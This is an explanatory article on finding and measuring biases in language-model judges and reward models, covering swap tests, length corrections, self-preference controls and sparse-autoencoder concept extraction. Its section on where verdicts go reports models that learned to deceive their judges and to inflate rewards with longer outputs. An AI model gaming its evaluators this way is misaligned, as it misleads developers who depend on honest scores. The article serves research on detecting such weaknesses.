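# Using Interpretability to Find and Check Biases in Language Model Evaluators

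## Language model evaluators and the tools for looking inside their preferences

A language model evaluator is a model that scores or ranks text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many of the tasks they care about, such as advice or creative writing, have no answer key. But evaluators favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists faults covered in guidance that Google published in October 2026, including a preference for longer answers, verdicts that change when the options are swapped, too much weight on grammar and formatting, and higher scores for answers from related models.

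Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's outputs in terms a person can follow, often by examining the numbers the model computes while producing them. Researchers have begun to apply it to evaluators, to check for faults like the ones Google lists and to find others that nobody has thought of yet.

### Three forms of evaluator

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer reads "Nine minutes for a hard yolk, six for a soft one." Another reads "Great question! It depends on how you like your yolk. For a soft yolk, boil the egg for six minutes. For a hard yolk, boil it for nine minutes. Enjoy!" Both answers give the same facts, but the second is friendlier and uses 30 words instead of 11.

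A pairwise judge is a language model that receives a question and two answers in one prompt and replies with a choice. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had the judge write a short explanation and then name assistant A, assistant B or a tie, where "A" is the label for whichever answer comes first. The prompt included instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but the judges were still sensitive to order and padding. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also mentions a listwise form, in which the judge ranks several answers at once.

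A pointwise judge sees one answer and gives it a score. It might give the short egg answer a 7 and, in a separate call, the long one an 8. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used whole-number scores from 0 to 9 and averaged them, weighted by the judge's probabilities, $s=\sum_x x\,p(x)$. A judge that puts probability 0.6 on a 7 and 0.4 on an 8 gives 7.4. Scoring one answer at a time avoids comparing pairs, whose number grows with the square of the number of models. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss small differences and may drift when someone replaces the judge model. Pairwise judging is the main way to collect preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution against a rubric. Because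 a pointwise judge sees only one answer, it cannot favor the first of two, but it can still favor long answers.

A reward model gives each answer a single number too, but it writes no explanation and follows no grading instructions. It learns its scores from examples in which a person or another model has already picked the better of two answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which converts two rewards into the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

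$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the long egg answer has a reward of 2 and the short one a reward of 1, the formula gives the long answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. So if the people or judges who made the choices tended to prefer chatty answers, the reward model will tend to learn that preference too.

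### Where the verdicts go

Some leaderboards use verdicts from language model judges. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, bases 15% of its main index on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how judges compare pairs of submissions on the quality of their analysis and presentation. For each comparison, one judge is drawn from a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The company says it uses a panel because of judges' bias towards their own model families. It also adjusts its scores on HealthBench, a medical test, for answer length.

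Other verdicts are used as training labels. Liu and colleagues had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, label about 164,000 answers, trained smaller judges on those labels, and then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward for training further models. Some of these models learned to write answers that deceived judges. One of them, with only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), won around 90% of its creative writing comparisons against a baseline on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark on which GPT-4.1 is the default judge. Checks for length, order and self-preference biases don't cover what that model had learned. More familiar biases also affect training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a model that raised its scores by writing longer outputs when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Answer lengths stayed much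 more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Evaluators such as reward models can also filter training data or pick the best of several answers that a model has drafted. To build the factuality part of their benchmark for reward models, Malik and colleagues had two language models independently judge each answer's accuracy, and kept the label only if both agreed. This removes errors on which the two judges differ, but not errors they share.

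### Audit and discovery

The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues began the formal study of language models as judges and introduced position, length and self-preference effects to the literature. They found that the order of answers and padding within them clearly affected judgments. Some of their results suggested self-preference, but they judged that they had too little data to settle the question, though later authors often cite the paper as if it had. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds all three effects in judges that handle images as well as text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found only a small position bias in five newer judges, and a length bias whose direction depended on the model.

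An audit checks whether a factor that somebody has already named influences an evaluator's verdicts, such as whether a judge favours longer answers, and by how much. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has an auditing method that models an evaluator's scores as a function of properties the researcher picks beforehand, such as an answer's length or the model that wrote it. Discovery means finding a factor that was not on the list. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, observe that most work since 2023 has tested a fixed set of suspected factors, and they set out to do without one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction more generally, separating tasks where a concept is the input from tasks where it is the output. A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in their sense.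 For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts which headlines people click.

It is hard to score methods for discovering what drives a judge's preferences, because nobody has the full list of drivers. Testing the methods on known biases partly solves this problem. Let $s$ be the probability that a method reports a driver that exists, and $f$ the probability that it reports one that doesn't. If the method does not report a possible driver, the odds that the driver exists are multiplied by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. With $f=0.1$, this factor is about 0.11 when $s=0.9$, which is strong evidence against the driver, but about 0.89 when $s=0.2$, which is almost no evidence. The only way to estimate $s$ is to run the method on cases where the drivers are already known from other evidence. If it misses a bias that behavioural tests have established, its failure to report other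 biases offers little reassurance.

Researchers can also test a discovery method on texts with known properties built in. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) generated 200 job application letters with 18 known properties, 16 of which their method was meant to recover. It recovered all 16. Planted properties give cleaner ground truth than a real bias does, but finding differences that someone put there on purpose is probably easier than finding what influences a judge.

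Checking a method against known biases works only if the judge has those biases on the same kind of data. After Soumik's results, researchers can't assume that a particular judge prefers long answers. Known biases are also presumably known because they are large or easy to test for, so a method's success rate on them is likely to overstate how well it finds other biases.

### From texts to directions

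An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. In the studies of evaluators, a model separate from the judge produces the embedding. Wedgwood and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers for each text. If it returned only three, the short egg answer might become (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) and the long one (0.4, 0.6, 0.5). Subtracting the short answer's list from the long one's gives (0.3, 0.4, 0), which describes how the two answers differ.

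A direction is a list of weights of the same length, say (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the difference by the weights, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, which is how far apart the two answers lie along this direction. If friendly answers generally lie further along it than curt ones, a researcher may want to name it "friendliness". That name is a guess, because the friendly answer in this pair is also the longer one, and the 0.5 could be due to friendliness, length or both.

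Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions automatically from the differences in thousands of answer pairs. It finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA doesn't require each direction to have a single meaning. If friendly answers in the data are mostly long, one component may well mix friendliness with length. The egg pair will also have a nonzero value on almost every component.

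A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works under a different constraint. It takes an input $x$, such as the difference between two embeddings, turns it into a list of feature values $z$, and rebuilds the input from those values. Peng and colleagues give a common version:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

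TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, while ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2$. Because only a few features can be active for any one input, each often comes to represent something recognisable. On the egg pair, an SAE might activate one feature for opening with a compliment and another for mentioning the reader's taste, and leave a feature for refusals at zero. Wedgwood and colleagues used 32 features, with about four active per pair, and gave them signed values, so that a positive value points to one answer and a negative value to the other.

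Here, a feature is a number the network computes, and a concept is a description in words. A feature is interpretable if its values track whether a single concept is present. Someone has to write that description and check that it matches the feature's values.

SAEs are a poor choice for audits, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge while arguing for their use in discovery. They cite an evaluation in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the language model's original activations. It covered 113 classification tasks, each a test of whether a text had a property chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original. Counting words is a better way to check for a suspected length bias.

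### Inside the judge

Activations are the numbers that the evaluator itself computes as it processes its prompt. The prompt passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. For a verdict on the egg pair, researchers usually look at the activations at the last position in the prompt, just before the judge names its choice. Moving the long answer from second to first changes these activations but not the embeddings of the two answers.

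A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from activations. The most common form computes $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. For example, a probe might learn to predict whether the longer egg answer came first. The weights $w$ are also a direction, so researchers can use them in interventions.

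A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the verdict depends on it. Interventions can test this. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, such as one for friendliness, to the activations to test whether the verdict moves towards the long answer. Ablation removes a direction or a component to test whether the verdict changes. Patching copies activations from one run, say with the long answer first, into another with the short answer first.

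In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish three claims that are easily confused: that a property can be decoded from a judge's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge relied on the property when it reached its own verdict. They present evidence for the first two but say they have not established the third.

### Three levels of access

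The tools a researcher can use on a given judge depend on how much access they have to it. The lowest level of access is to texts and verdicts, which any evaluator provides. With these, a researcher can swap the order of two answers, edit one of them and ask again, or relate verdicts to measured properties, as AISI does. This access is enough to detect position bias. When Wedgwood and colleagues randomised the order of their 27,734 answer pairs, claude-sonnet-4.5 chose the second answer 61.2% of the time.

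Researchers can even discover biases at this level if the judge explains its verdicts. Arnaudo and colleagues asked a judge how the two items in each pair differed, grouped its remarks into features, and fitted a model in which the first item wins on a cited feature with probability $\sigma(\Delta+\beta)$. $\Delta$ is the gap between the items' scores on that feature, and $\beta$ accounts for any bias towards one position. The method's weakness is that it relies on the judge's explanations, which are more text from the same model and may leave out whatever actually decided the verdict.

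Embeddings from a separate model let researchers compare thousands of answers along axes that nobody chose in advance, but they give no new access to the judge. The method cannot use any information about a text that the embeddings leave out. Features built from the difference between two answers also cannot represent position bias, because the order of presentation is not a property of either text. Self-preference is only partly visible, through traces of style that identify which model wrote an answer. The results are also correlations, so the judge may be responding to something else that tends to accompany the axis.

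Activations reflect the whole prompt, including its order, and researchers can intervene on them, but this requires access to the model's weights. Mukherjee and Sitaram assembled 64 open-weight evaluators with between 0.36 and 405 billion parameters, and could intervene on 41 of the 50 that write out verdicts. Memory limits or restricted access to layers prevented interventions on the other nine. Outside researchers have no comparable access to closed commercial judges, which include all three models on Artificial Analysis' pairwise panel. They can study these judges through texts, verdicts and embeddings from other models, but can only guess what happens inside by analogy with open models.

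## Behavioural tests that establish the known biases

In a behavioural test, researchers change something that should not affect a judge's verdict, such as the order of the answers, and count how often the verdict changes. These tests establish which biases an interpretability method ought to recover, how strong each bias is, and which judges have it.

### Position

In the swap test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. The texts stay the same, so a change of winner can't come from their quality. Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y to each of five questions, where "A" always means the answer shown first:

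| Question | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (X wins) | B (X wins) | Consistent |
| 2 | B (Y wins) | A (Y wins) | Consistent |
| 3 | A (X wins) | A (Y wins) | Favours the first answer |
| 4 | A (X wins) | A (Y wins) | Favours the first answer |
| 5 | B (Y wins) | B (X wins) | Favours the second answer |

The judge keeps the same winner on two questions out of five, so its position consistency is 0.4. Its bias looks smaller when we count how often it picks each position, because it picks the first answer in only six of its ten verdicts. A judge that favoured the first answer on some questions and the second on equally many would look unbiased on that count, even if it was hardly ever consistent. The 61.2% that Wedgwood and colleagues measured by randomising the order is also a net figure.

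Shi, Ma and colleagues ran the swap test on 15 judges in *Judging the Judges* (2025). (Soumik's paper is a different study with the same main title.) They collected over 150,000 evaluations on 22 tasks from MTBench (chat questions) and DevBench (software development). About 40 models supplied the answers.

Alongside position consistency, they report preference fairness, which gives the direction of the inconsistency. For two answers, their formula simplifies to $(r-p)/n$, where $p$ is the number of pairs on which the judge favours the first answer, $r$ is the number on which it favours the second, and $n$ is the total number of pairs. The judge in the table scores $(1-2)/5=-0.2$. A judge that always picked the second answer would score 1.

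Their remaining metric, repetition stability, checks whether the inconsistency is just randomness. Shi and colleagues sent some prompts three times unchanged and measured how often the most common verdict appeared, so that A, A, B scores 2/3. A judge that flipped a coin would average 0.75. With three repeats and a stability of $S$, two identical runs disagree about $2(1-S)$ of the time. GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97 on MTBench, which implies 6% disagreement from randomness alone, but it changed its winner on 18% of pairs when the order changed. So the order did affect GPT-4, though perhaps a third of its apparent position bias was noise.

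GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest consistency on MTBench, at 0.82, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0.57. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell to 0.23, and nearly all its inconsistent pairs favoured the second answer. The direction of a judge's bias can also change between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no bias on MTBench (0.01) but favoured the second answer on DevBench (0.22), whereas GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, which favours the first answer. A researcher testing whether a method detects position bias therefore has to measure the bias on the same prompts that the method will use.

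Shi and colleagues found that answer length had little to do with position bias, and that judges were much more consistent when one answer was clearly better. The second result comes partly from how they measured the quality gap, which was the distance of a model's win rate from 50%. They counted each inconsistent pair as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50%, so inconsistent pairs would tend to show a small gap regardless of the answers' quality. It is still plausible that order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

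Soumik found a small position bias in newer judges using a different test, in which both answers were identical and the judge could call a tie, so a judge that notices the duplication will pass. Soumik also tested real pairs from MT-Bench, asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagreed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, this produced ties on 32.8% of comparisons. Some of those will be ties that the judge declared in both orders, but the figure suggests that order can still change many verdicts even if the judge favours neither position overall.

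### Length

Changing an answer's length also changes its text, so length has no equivalent of the swap test. Researchers either compare answers that already differ in length and estimate the effect of length statistically, or have a language model rewrite answers to be longer or shorter.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took the statistical route. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The baseline was also GPT-4 Turbo, so by construction it scores 50% against itself. When the researchers told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the verdicts, which in slightly simplified notation is:

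$$p(\text{model wins})=\sigma\big(\theta+\phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s)+\psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh makes each extra word count for less as the gap grows. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero. If a model writes answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's but is otherwise equal to it, and $\phi=0.6$, the predicted win rate is 61% and the corrected win rate is 50%.

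After the correction, the concise prompt gave a win rate of 41.9% and the detailed prompt gave 51.6%. The correlation between the model ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression needs both long and short answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, so some corrected win rates may be wrong. Even with more data, if long answers contain more useful information, the regression would attribute the effect of that information to length and remove both effects.

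Rewriting gives more control, but language models rarely change only what they are told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how badly this can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, which made the reward model seem to dislike opening vowels. To remove this error, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and compared the two rewrites, both free of typos. Both scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared.

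On several leading reward models, this double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. However, their method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is reasonable for typos but less so for length, because a model must choose what to add when it lengthens an answer and what to cut when it shortens one.

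*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which is estimated with conditional entropy. With GPT-4 as judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the same answer was pasted three times in a row, it lost more often than it won, and long answers full of broad, unrelated details lost heavily. These results suggest that GPT-4 favoured long answers mostly because they contained more information.

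Some judges, however, prefer padded answers. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts, and scored each judge by its rate of preferring the longer version minus its rate of preferring the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The two negative scores reflect net differences of two and six verdicts out of 50, too few to conclude that either judge dislikes length. In a companion test, where the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. For judges that also handle images, *MM-JudgeBias* reports that padding harms their judgements more than order does.

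### Formatting

Formatting is easier to edit than length, since removing bold type leaves every word in place. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained one of six patterns (bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative opening) and made a copy of each without the pattern, which gave them 200 pairs per pattern. An unbiased evaluator should prefer the version with the pattern about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred it in 76% to 90% of cases, depending on the pattern.

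Reward models varied much more. FsfairX, a widely used one, preferred bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%, but emojis only 15%. Another group had fine-tuned FsfairX to remove several biases, but formatting was not among them. The resulting model, OffsetBias, preferred bold text less often than FsfairX (77.5%) but lists more often (84%).

Zhang and colleagues also showed how little data it takes to create such a preference. They took 71,600 preference pairs, deleted every example that contained the pattern being tested, and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time. Then they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% (about 500 pairs at most) it reached 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised that preference from 57.5% to 88%. Language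 models trained with the biased reward models used more of the favoured formatting.

This experiment could also be used to test interpretability methods, because the planted bias is in the evaluator and researchers know where it came from and roughly how strong it is. In Arnaudo and colleagues' study, the planted properties were in the job letters.

Newer judges also prefer formatting. In Soumik's tests it was the largest bias by far, with scores of +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o on pairs that differed only in whether they used markdown, the markup behind headings, bold text and lists. Two people reviewing 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, although two annotators is a very small sample.

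### Self-preference

A judge may pick its own answer over a better one because it can't tell which is better, rather than because it favours itself. A question the judge got wrong is probably hard for it, so it may fail to recognise the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a null model to separate the two. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or a panel of other models. For each question they found another model whose answer was also worse than the reference, and had the judge compare that answer with the reference too. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes against the reference, the quantity of interest is

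$$\Delta s = s(\text{own answer, reference}) - s(\text{other model's answer, reference})$$

Under the null hypothesis, the average of $\Delta s$ is zero or less, meaning that the judge on average scores its own bad answers no higher than other models' bad answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.5%, which earlier studies would have counted as self-preference. This was only 0.3 percentage points above the control.

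The researchers reproduced the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Evaluator uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, which leaves 10.4% above the control. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for the worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

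But seven of the 11 judges tested on MMLU still showed a significant excess of self-preference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the excess grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points. On AlpacaEval, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed none, while the 32-billion-parameter model had an excess of 11.9 points.

The control matches answers only on whether they lost to the reference, not on how badly they lost or how persuasive they were. For open-ended tasks, the labels come from language models. Some samples are also very small. The largest excess on maths problems, 20 points for Qwen2.5 72B, comes from 20 questions. Even a real excess doesn't show that the judge recognises its own writing, because it may favour a style that it also writes in. Still, the re-analysis changes what we should expect an interpretability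 method to find. For example, a method that detects no self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU is probably right.

### Three definitions of bias

Researchers define "bias" in different ways. Some mean that an evaluator's verdict changes after an edit that preserves the content. Others mean that its verdicts differ from people's, and still others that they differ from a known right answer.

The edit definition isolates a single cause and doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is better. It works well for order, since swapping two answers leaves both texts intact, but less well for length, because padding may make an answer worse. If Claude Sonnet 4 does prefer unpadded answers, it is biased under this definition, although many readers would call that preference good judgement.

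Under the human definition, evaluators stand in for people, so a preference that people share is arguably not a fault. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because people showed similar biases on the data they had analysed. This became a problem when models exploited the judge's preferences in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. Human votes may also reward padding. In a set of Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and nobody knows how much of the difference was useful.

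Problems with a known right answer, such as maths problems, give firmer evidence of bias than human preferences do, because the right answer doesn't depend on what people prefer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes tests in which wrong answers come with invented citations, or with equations and neat step headings while the right answers are in plain text. A judge that prefers the wrong answers is clearly making a mistake. But a judge that can't do the maths will fail such tests even if it has no bias, and many of the tasks developers use judges for have no answer key.

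In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the edit and human definitions to the same pairs. They used double rewrites to make answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Evaluators preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the more structured version 89.5%. Structure is therefore the larger bias by the edit definition, but people also liked structured answers. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. Across all five features, evaluators disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

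The judge that prefers the 30-word answer about boiling eggs to the 11-word one is biased under the edit definition if the extra words caused the verdict, since both answers give the same facts. It isn't biased under the human definition if most people also prefer the longer, friendlier answer. An answer key can't separate the two answers because both are right. If the long answer added that eggs straight from the fridge need another minute, the edit definition would no longer apply, because the content would have changed and the judge might be rewarding the tip. If the long answer instead gave the wrong time, the answer key would show that the judge made an error, but not whether length or ignorance caused it.

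### How large the biases are

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that combines edits with human labels to try to separate bias from ignorance. The researchers started from pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. For style biases, a language model rewrote the worse answer to include a tempting feature, such as a citation, and removed that feature from the better one. A stronger model then checked the style and identity pairs, and the researchers dropped those on which it no longer agreed with the human choice. The benchmark covers 12 biases, with 291 to 500 pairs for each.

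Its main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Excluding pairs the judge first got wrong removes much of the effect of ignorance. The table gives the rates, in percent, for four of the 11 judges and two of the seven reward models. The overall figure covers all 12 biases for judges but only nine for reward models, because tests such as position don't apply to reward models.

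| Evaluator | Length | Formatting | Citations | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | – | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 6.3 | – | 23.3 |

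The two reward models are almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, yet one is twice as sensitive to the added features as the other. High accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to bias. *BiasScope* (2026) also reports high error rates for strong judges on JudgeBench-Pro, a benchmark designed to be harder.

The lower rates in the table need careful interpretation because the measure ignores verdicts that change from wrong to correct. Even an unbiased evaluator would have a rate above zero if its verdicts shifted a little with every rewrite. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct. For the Skywork model, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference just short of statistical significance. The evidence of bias is much stronger for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became correct.

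None of these judges is as recent as those on Artificial Analysis' panel, so the rates may not hold for current commercial judges. Qwen3-8B may still be more useful for testing interpretability methods, because its weights are public and nearly half of its correct verdicts change when the worse answer comes first. If a method that reads activations can't find position bias in Qwen3-8B, the problem is very likely with the method.

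## How concept extraction turns verdicts into named preference axes

Behavioural tests check for biases that someone already suspects. Concept extraction starts from a large set of verdicts and lists ways the answers differ, each with a short description and an estimate of how strongly it is associated with winning.

Movva, Milli and colleagues developed the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) to find out what people reward when they choose between chatbot answers. They applied it to seven datasets of human choices. Wedgwood and colleagues then used it to study judges, replacing the human choices with verdicts from gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview.

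Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its answers differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences associated with being chosen. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, nobody can learn from that dataset whether a judge rewards politeness. So the method first finds how the answers differ, without using the verdicts, and then uses the verdicts to find which differences are associated with being chosen.

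### From answers to differences

Wedgwood and colleagues combined three public datasets of human comparisons of chatbot answers: Community Alignment, PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, which left 27,734 pairs. Correctness would decide most verdicts on the removed prompts, and the method is unlikely to detect it because two answers to a sum, for example, can have almost the same embedding even if one is wrong. The results therefore apply to things like advice, opinions and creative writing, not to how the three judges grade maths or facts.

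For each pair, a random draw decides which answer is A and which is B. The method then subtracts B's embedding from A's:

$$d = e_A - e_B$$

Much of what the answers share cancels out. Both answers about boiling eggs mention eggs, yolks and minutes, so $d$ mostly reflects differences in qualities like friendliness and length.

The prompt isn't used to compute $d$. Movva and colleagues checked how much information this loses by predicting human choices with and without the prompt. They scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Embeddings of the answers alone reached 0.717 on average, and the best way of adding the prompt reached 0.726. The researchers suggest that answers often reveal what the user asked for, as when one begins "For a trip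 to Rome under $1000". But on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, adding the prompt raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, so the loss isn't always negligible.

### The sparse autoencoder

The next step is to train an SAE on the differences. Both studies used a very small one, with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. SAEs that researchers train on the activations of language models may need tens of thousands of features, because they have to represent almost anything a text could be about. Movva and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways. The equations are much the same as for a standard SAE, with BatchTopK in place of ReLU and TopK:

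$$z=\mathrm{BatchTopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,d+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat d=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\hat d$ is the rebuilt difference.

BatchTopK is a variant of the TopK rule, which keeps the same number of values for every input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead. Suppose a batch has two pairs, the limit is two features per pair on average, and the encoder gives these (invented) values:

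| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Pair 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

TopK would keep two values in each row, including the small 0.3 in the second. BatchTopK keeps the four values in the table that are largest in magnitude (3.0, −2.5, 2.0 and 1.8), so the first pair gets three active features and the second gets one. This suits preference data because some pairs of answers differ in many ways and others hardly at all. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a pair's features don't depend on the other pairs in the batch.

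The negative value in the table survives because of a change that Movva and colleagues made. A standard SAE sets negative values to zero. On differences between answers, a zero could then mean either that neither answer mentions, say, the environment, or that B mentions it more. In practice, such SAEs learned two features for the same concept, one for each direction. Allowing negative values lets a single feature cover both: positive if A has more of the concept, negative if B does. ("Largest" then has to mean furthest from zero, or hardly any negative values would be kept.)

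"Matryoshka", after the Russian nesting dolls, describes how the SAE is trained. Training for sparsity favors narrow features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once the SAE has a separate feature for that name. This keeps one feature active instead of two, but the general feature no longer covers every female name. In preference data, a feature for refusals might likewise stop responding to refusals of medical questions, and someone who read only its description would not know. The SAE may also merge two properties that usually occur together into one feature, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

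Matryoshka training counters the first problem by making the SAE rebuild its input more than once, using more of its features each time. In the preference studies it does so twice:

$$L=\lVert d-\hat d_{8}\rVert^2+\lVert d-\hat d_{32}\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat d_8$ uses only the first eight features and $\hat d_{32}$ uses all 32. Because the first eight must work reasonably well on their own, they tend to capture broad differences, and the other 24 can capture more specific ones.

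Using 32 features is a compromise. Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128. Going from 32 to 128 cut the share of features that were both well described and distinct from one another by about a quarter, and didn't improve predictions of human choices. But the total number of distinct features still rose, for example from 24 to 72 on Community Alignment.

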